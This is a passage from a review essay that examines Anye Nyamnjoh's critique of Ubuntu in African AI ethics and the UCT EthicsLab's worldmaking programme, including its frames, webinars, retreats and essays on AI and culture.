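But two of the principles do change what researchers have to do. Under the third, they should carry out AI health research only if there is infrastructure to share the resulting technology fairly, which would prevent some projects from starting. Under the fourth, consent often requires each person's agreement, approval by the community and endorsement by local gatekeepers. In the kidney disease example, the company would have needed the town's approval as well as the 3,000 signatures.

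Odero and colleagues admit that the biggest limitation of Ubuntu is its unclear idea of "community", which could be local, national or international. They add that Ubuntu was historically a local concept, and that people sometimes regarded members of other ethnic groups as less human. This is awkward for a framework that relies on communal approval, because it leaves open whether a migrant who has lived in a town for ten years gets a say. They also repeat de Vries's warning that careless appeals to Ubuntu may protect a conservative patriarchy.

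The journal published the peer reviews with the paper, and the experts judged this kind of work differently. Ali Husnain wanted examples of how community consent would work in a real project, and asked how Ubuntu goes beyond "aligning" with existing principles. Nyamnjoh raised much the same concerns the following year. James Shaw thought Ubuntu's strength was that it unites otherwise disconnected principles around the good of the community. This is probably the best defence of Ubuntu as an orientation. A hospital committee with ten separate principles may well make better decisions if it understands their shared purpose, even if Ubuntu adds no new principle.

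The more recent *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) makes more progress with a single case. An AI system correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends an evidence-based treatment, but takes little account of the patient's family obligations, religion or ability to follow the treatment. The recommendation may be the best available in terms of accuracy, but under Ubuntu it must also support the relationships that make care possible. This use of Ubuntu passes Nyamnjoh's test about what is at stake because it changes what counts as a good result, though a thoughtful doctor might well have raised the same problem without it.

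### A different doubt about Ubuntu

In *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025), published a few months before Nyamnjoh's essay, Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds argues that Ubuntu lacks clear norms, that developers could not apply it to AI, and that it does not represent the whole continent. He accepts that engineers can design technology around values, but only when they know what those values require. He says the familiar summary of Ubuntu, "a person is a person through others", gives a programmer no instruction, and notes that it became popular only in the early 1990s.

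Yilma then looked for Ubuntu in the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the five African countries that had published one in English. None of them mentions it. He makes a partial exception for Benin, whose strategy includes "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among the things designers should consider. Even this exception may be too generous, since the first four also appear together in the United Nations' 2030 development agenda. Five strategies is a small sample, and the restriction to English excluded Algeria and Senegal. Still, if Ubuntu were guiding African AI policy, at least one of the five should have mentioned it.

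Yilma and Nyamnjoh agree that writers on AI ethics claim more for Ubuntu than they have shown, but they want different changes. Yilma wants African institutions to define African AI ethics and spell out its principles. He also looks for values that are unique to African communities, so he gives Ubuntu little credit for solidarity, which people elsewhere value too. Nyamnjoh asks what an idea does in an argument, which seems the better test. Few moral ideas belong to one continent, and requiring uniqueness would disqualify most "Western" values as well. Defining African AI ethics would also bring back the disputes over Africanness that Nyamnjoh has spent much of his career studying. Yilma's demand is easier to meet, though, because a ministry could publish a list of principles next year, while it is hard to say when the work of turning Ubuntu into a critical method would be finished.

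### How well the essay stands up

Nyamnjoh doesn't explain in the essay how he chose his literature. He writes of "many texts" and "a recurring pattern", but includes no reference list and doesn't say how many papers he read, so readers can't tell whether the pattern appears in most of the field or only in a handful of weak papers.

The best reply is that he was writing a short blog piece, and that the pattern is easy to find once he has described it. Gwagwa and his co-authors fit it well, and Odero and her co-authors fit it in part. *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, a systematic review from 2026, still presents Ubuntu mainly as a source of relationality, communal well-being and mutual responsibility, though a review may leave out detail from the work it covers. These examples support the claim that the pattern exists, but to show that it is common, someone would have to collect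 the papers systematically and apply his questions to each.

The more serious objection is that Nyamnjoh criticises papers for leaving out how Ubuntu would change institutions, and then leaves it out himself. He wants collective oversight of data but doesn't describe who would sit on the oversight body, what it could forbid or how a dissenter could appeal.

Nyamnjoh could fairly answer that a critic may point out a gap without filling it, and that his closing questions are useful because an editor could already send them to an author. But he asks for a method, and people usually expect a method to have steps. One worked case, going from a harm to a rule that Ubuntu supports and liberal ethics does not, would have supported his argument better than the general description. Mensah and van Wynsberghe's environmental argument provides part of what he needs, but he himself says it does not set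 out a procedure.

### From representation to resistance

Three months later Nyamnjoh gave his talk, subtitled "From cultural representation to political resistance", at Stellenbosch University. In the abstract, he complains that debates often reduce Africa's contribution to a "singular invocation of Ubuntu". De Vries makes a similar complaint in a 2024 article, pointing to African thinkers who start from movement and encounters with strangers, and who get little attention when bioethicists treat Ubuntu as the only African idea.

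In the July essay, Nyamnjoh mostly asked whether Ubuntu changes concepts. In the October talk he went further, wanting people to use it to "shift power" and question systemic inequities, including by scrutinizing AI's power to shape people's social worlds. This is a harder test than the ones in the essay, because a paper could redefine privacy and still leave the same companies holding the data.

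Resistance is also in some tension with Ubuntu, because it usually means conflict and the abstract describes Ubuntu as a philosophy of interdependence and "communal harmony". A company could even appeal to harmony against its critics, by asking a town to stop complaining and cooperate. Nyamnjoh might reply that there is no harmony to protect where one side takes and the other loses, so resisting is a way of repairing the relationship. The feminist reworking of Ubuntu suggests this reply. The abstract is too short to show whether he would argue this, and he does not appear to have published the talk as a paper.

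He has also said little about personhood and technology. In his University of Cape Town profile he writes that he wants African scholarship to inform concepts such as personhood, justice and moral responsibility, and "the boundaries of what counts as ethics". In the 2025 essay he discusses personhood mainly in relation to privacy, and treats the person in a dataset as embedded in relations with others. The persons he discusses are human beings whom AI affects. Other philosophers have asked what Ubuntu implies for social robots, and Yilma cites several of them. Nyamnjoh does not appear to have written about whether an AI system could itself be a person or have moral status.

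## Ethics as worldmaking: the research programme and its work on AI

Nyamnjoh also mentions AI's "worldmaking power" in the abstract for his Stellenbosch talk. Worldmaking is the EthicsLab's idea that technologies, and ethical choices about them, help make the social and political worlds people live in. Nyamnjoh explains the idea in his December 2025 article, in which he invites scholars and artists to join the programme he coordinates.

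Nyamnjoh writes that technologies "do not merely influence the future" but already help to make up the world around us, sometimes reinforcing a hierarchy and sometimes unsettling it. In his view, anyone judging a technology should therefore ask who flourishes with it, who ends up at the margins, and which ways of living are desirable or just. He quotes Jantina de Vries, the lab's director, who says that ethics is "not a checklist" but a practice of worldmaking.

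Suppose a hospital buys software to decide which patients get appointments first. A reviewer with a checklist would ask whether patients agreed to the use of their records, whether the records are secure, and whether the software works equally well for men and women. The software could pass every check and still change the hospital. If it favours patients who are likely to turn up, people who depend on unreliable buses will wait longer, and some will stop coming. Nurses may lose the authority they had to make exceptions. After a few years, the hospital will serve a different group of patients, even though nobody has broken a rule.

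The contrast slightly understates the value of checklists. A reviewer could add an item about patients who live far away. A hospital can also fail a checklist, while it is hard to say what failing at worldmaking would involve. Nyamnjoh puts it more mildly than de Vries, writing that ethics is "not only a list of rules".

The idea also combines the claim that technologies shape societies, which few people would deny, with the claim that ethics makes worlds. The second claim is much more ambitious, because most ethicists write papers and sit on committees, and many of their recommendations change very little. Nyamnjoh seems to answer that ethics includes imagining alternatives, which somebody has to do before anyone can build them.

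### Choosing between two policies

A harder test is whether worldmaking helps people decide. For example, a health ministry might have two legal options for getting an AI tool that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays, but only enough money for one. A foreign company's tool is ready now and very accurate, but the company would keep the scans on its own servers and could raise the price later. A local university could build a tool that the ministry would own, but this would take three years and the tool would miss more cases at first.

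Thinking about worlds draws the ministry's attention to things it might otherwise overlook, such as its dependence on one supplier and the skills local engineers would gain. But an official could say that either tool leads to the "just, generous, and life-affirming" futures De Vries wants. The foreign tool would save more lives over the next three years, while the local one would leave the country better able to look after itself. Worldmaking offers no way to weigh these benefits against each other. It also requires officials to predict how a technology will change a society, which people do badly.

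The wider questions could still improve the decision. For example, an official who noticed the risk of dependence might buy the foreign tool but insist on a right to move the scans elsewhere. That improvement is worthwhile, though it is probably the most the idea can achieve by itself.

One defence is that critics don't have to offer a plan. At a lab webinar in November 2025, Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa presented African feminism as a set of tools for questioning claims that AI is neutral or inevitable. According to EthicsLab's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), they resisted the expectation that Africa must produce neat alternatives to systems it did not design. This defence is fair to critics but less useful to the ministry, which has to sign a contract.

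### Eight pictures of Africa and AI

Nyamnjoh uses the idea of worldmaking most fully in *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, a 2026 article in Africa Is a Country that he wrote with Scott Timcke, a political theorist who works on capitalism and AI. They describe eight "frames", or pictures of what Africa is and what AI is for. Each frame puts somebody at the centre and leaves something out.

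| Frame | Who is at the centre | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | The state as planner of growth | Debt, dependence and uneven ownership |
| Vulnerability | People exposed to surveillance, bias and exclusion | Africans who contest and shape technology |
| Anti-colonial | Workers and communities who lose labour, resources and data | Differences within Africa, and room to negotiate |
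| Sovereignty | The state as author of the rules | Reliance on foreign cloud services, models and consultants |
| Ubuntu | The person in a community | Control of infrastructure, capital and standards |
| Linguistic justice | Speakers of languages that AI handles badly | Ownership and power |
| Market pragmatist | Investors, firms and regulators | Labour, ownership and democratic accountability |
| Frugal innovator | Local builders who improvise with little | The need for public investment |

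Nyamnjoh and Timcke find the renaissance frame in the African Union's AI strategy and the market frame in the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area. They cite InkubaLM, a language model from the company Lelapa AI, as an example of the frugal innovator. They point out that the frames support one another. A government can borrow the anti-colonial critique to argue for sovereignty, and praise for ingenuity can make scarcity look less like a political failure.

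They argue that these frames help make Africa what it is, because people build institutions to serve whatever a frame draws attention to. This is plausible, but they don't trace any of the eight from a document to a budget, a law or a public body. They observe that a state can declare authority over its data while still depending on foreign cloud services. In that case, the frame has changed the state's policy documents much more than its control over its data.

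Nyamnjoh and Timcke decline to say which frame is true, but their criticisms suggest a preference. They fault the Ubuntu and language frames for leaving control of infrastructure where it is, the market frame for pushing aside workers and democratic accountability, and the sovereignty frame for assuming that the state will free people. Anyone who accepted these criticisms would favour policies that give more control to the people they affect, and would not assume that a ministry speaks for those people. By that standard, the local X-ray tool would deserve support only if clinics and patients had a say in it. This standard gives the ministry more guidance than worldmaking does, but it needs its own justification, since many patients might prefer an early diagnosis to a say in procurement.

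In 2025 Nyamnjoh used the idea of data colonialism to criticise individual consent. But in the article, a year later, he and Timcke warn that an anti-colonial account can attribute so much to outside domination that it neglects what Africans do for themselves.

### How the programme works

The programme's webinars began in 2023. The EthicsLab (2023) announced four for that year, starting in March with a discussion of what it would mean to engage ethically with Africa as a place, an idea and a source of knowledge. Caesar Atuire, who leads the lab's solidarity index, was one of the speakers. By December 2025 people could take part by speaking at a webinar, joining a retreat, becoming a resident at the lab or applying for a catalyst grant. The EthicsLab's programme page lists only webinars as recent projects, so the talks are much easier to assess than the grants.

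The artist Ralph Borland held a two-month residency in late 2025. He drew and sculpted inside a brain scanner at Groote Schuur Hospital, and he and a neuroimaging researcher turned the results into three-dimensional maps of his brain activity (EthicsLab, *Art, Imagination, and Science*, 2026). Davids (2025), in *Programme sprouts new idea at UCT’s Neuroscience Institute*, reports that Anye Nyamnjoh introduced Borland's closing lecture by saying that art can "expose power" and change how people understand the world. Nyamnjoh added that the lab wanted to explore how storytellers also act as ethicists.

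*In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (Piotrowska, 2026) argues that Francis Nyamnjoh's idea of incompleteness challenges the promotion of AI as a source of final answers, because he holds that nobody's knowledge is whole. A doctor who agreed would weigh the software's diagnosis alongside the patient's account and the nurse's. But a company could agree that its model is incomplete and ask for more African data to complete it. Francis Nyamnjoh would presumably object that nothing, including more data, can cure incompleteness in his sense.

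De Vries, who spoke to Piotrowska at the lab, is wary of simple accounts of exploitation. She said that Kenyan data workers need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but that their jobs also bring income where there is little other work.

Yousif Hassan, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan, has given a webinar on AI and development and attended the 2024 retreat. In the Ford School's *Hassan joins global effort to center African perspectives in technology ethics* (2026), he credits the lab with presenting African intellectual traditions as "foundational" to AI governance. Anye Nyamnjoh's essay on Ubuntu suggests being careful with this word, because calling a tradition foundational doesn't show what the tradition changes.

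### The webinars on images and colonialism

In August 2023 the lab asked whether image generators challenge stereotypes of Africa or repeat them. Arsenii Alenichev of the University of Oxford and two colleagues had tried to use the image generator Midjourney to subvert the stereotypes in global health photography. EthicsLab's *Can generative AI shift power?*, an unsigned recap, reports that across many prompts the program mostly showed white people giving care and black people receiving it. The Nigerian artist Malik Afegbua had more success with fashion pictures of elderly Africans, but he sometimes had to redraw the images in Photoshop and upload them again. A skilled artist can evidently work around the bias for one series of pictures, but other people who type a prompt still get the stereotype.

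Both speakers objected that AI reduces Africans to a stereotype. The lab noted that a person who enters "black African" also expects something recognisably African, and wondered whether the problem lies partly in what the stereotype contains, not only in having one. This is close to Anye Nyamnjoh's work on who counts as African, though his name does not appear in the recap.

That November, Everisto Benyera, Catriona Gray and Michael Kwet discussed whether it helps to call new technologies colonial. EthicsLab's *Are emerging technologies colonial?* (2023) reports that the panel thought it does, because companies develop technology in a world economy that colonialism shaped. Kwet complained that many accounts never name a coloniser, and he wanted them to name American technology companies. He proposed a socialist programme that includes social ownership of computing and redistribution of wealth.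 His account fits less well when an African government buys surveillance equipment from China.

Gray thought that writers rely too much on comparing data to stolen land. She wanted them to study how data extraction depends on colonial power relations that still exist, and why it affects some people more than others. Her objection also applies to Anye Nyamnjoh's 2025 essay, which makes the same comparison. A border agency can copy a Malian's fingerprints as easily as a Canadian's, but a Malian who needs a visa has far less chance to refuse, and the comparison to land doesn't explain why.

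Later webinars have drawn on African sources other than Ubuntu. In *Who Gets to Define Computation?*, Omoregie (2026) argues that Ifá, a West African system of divination, is a kind of computation because its practitioners follow rules for combining and interpreting symbols. The programme therefore covers more varied African thought than the debates Nyamnjoh criticises, in which Ubuntu is taken to represent the whole continent.

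### The retreats of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 the lab held a three-day retreat on AI as worldmaking at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study. EthicsLab's *Artificial Intelligence as Worldmaking* (2024) names fifteen people in a group photograph, including Anye Nyamnjoh, both directors, Hassan, Timcke and the three speakers from the colonialism webinar. Paola Ricaurte-Quijano and Sebastián Lehuedé also attended. In a webinar for the lab on AI in Chile, Lehuedé asked whether digital sovereignty is a good response to AI's colonial side.

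The participants treated AI as a combination of institutions, values, interests, techniques and infrastructure rather than a neutral tool. They compared African and Latin American debates, looked at data centres and supply chains, and asked under what conditions AI could free people instead of reinforcing inequality. The lab reported that a network of scholars had formed and planned to keep meeting in small groups. Nyamnjoh and Timcke's article came less than two years later, though they do not present it as a product of the retreat.

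In October 2025, the lab and UCT's English department took writers, artists and literary scholars to a retreat at Boschendal, in the winelands outside Cape Town. They asked what happens to imagination, originality and authorship when machines can produce stories and pictures. EthicsLab's *When imagination becomes the site of ethics* (2025) describes some of the exercises, including one in which participants wrote their own endings to stories that an AI system had begun, then discussed the moral choices in ending a story. In another session, they compared their sketches with AI versions.

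The participants left with six questions, including whether global talk of AI as inevitable stops people from imagining alternatives, and what makes art African when an artist uses an AI system. Nyamnjoh has asked a similar question about universities for years, but the list is the lab's rather than his own.

### The lab's essays and posts of 2026

Two unsigned essays on AI and culture followed in May 2026, both of which EthicsLab's *Preface* (2026) links to the Boschendal retreat. EthicsLab's *Generative AI* (2026) compares the views of the filmmaker Kirby Ferguson, who holds that all creative work copies and recombines earlier work, and the scholar Kate Crawford, who warns that AI companies are filling culture with "slop", or cheap mass-produced content. The lab thinks both have a point and looks for the threshold where copying stops nourishing culture and starts polluting it. It doesn't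 locate the threshold, but it distinguishes a Bronx DJ who loops records from a corporation that takes the world's art without consent.

EthicsLab's *Generative AI, Authorship, and the Dialectics of Imitation* (2026) is about Mauricio Bustos, a Chilean producer who used AI to make a song in the style of the pop star Bad Bunny. Bustos said that such tools open music to people without studios or good voices. The lab replies that AI lets more people make songs but doesn't give them an audience, and that his song spread because it sounded like someone famous. It also suggests that fans help to create a star's fame, so the imitation is partly a form of participation. Even if that is true, it hardly gives a fan permission to use the star's voice.

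In August 2026 Anass Sedrati, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, lectured at the lab on whether AI manipulates people. In the notice for EthicsLab's *Is AI Manipulating Us?*, he warns that some systems exploit existing human weaknesses and proposes audits and safety standards to protect independent judgement. About two weeks later, the lab posted *Is AI Manipulation Always Wrong?*, which is about what happens when influence bypasses a person's reflection.

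The lab also co-hosted a retreat that month on who is responsible when AI causes harm. The EthicsLab's summary does not name the participants or report any conclusions. Responsibility is difficult to assign because many people can contribute to the harm. If a clinic's software misses a tumour, the developer may have tested it badly, the ministry may have bought it too quickly, and the doctor may have trusted it too much. The idea of incompleteness seems to support sharing the responsibility, since none of them acted alone, but each could then blame the others while the patient got nothing. Courts in many countries deal with a similar problem by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves. An ethics of interdependence could easily adopt that rule.
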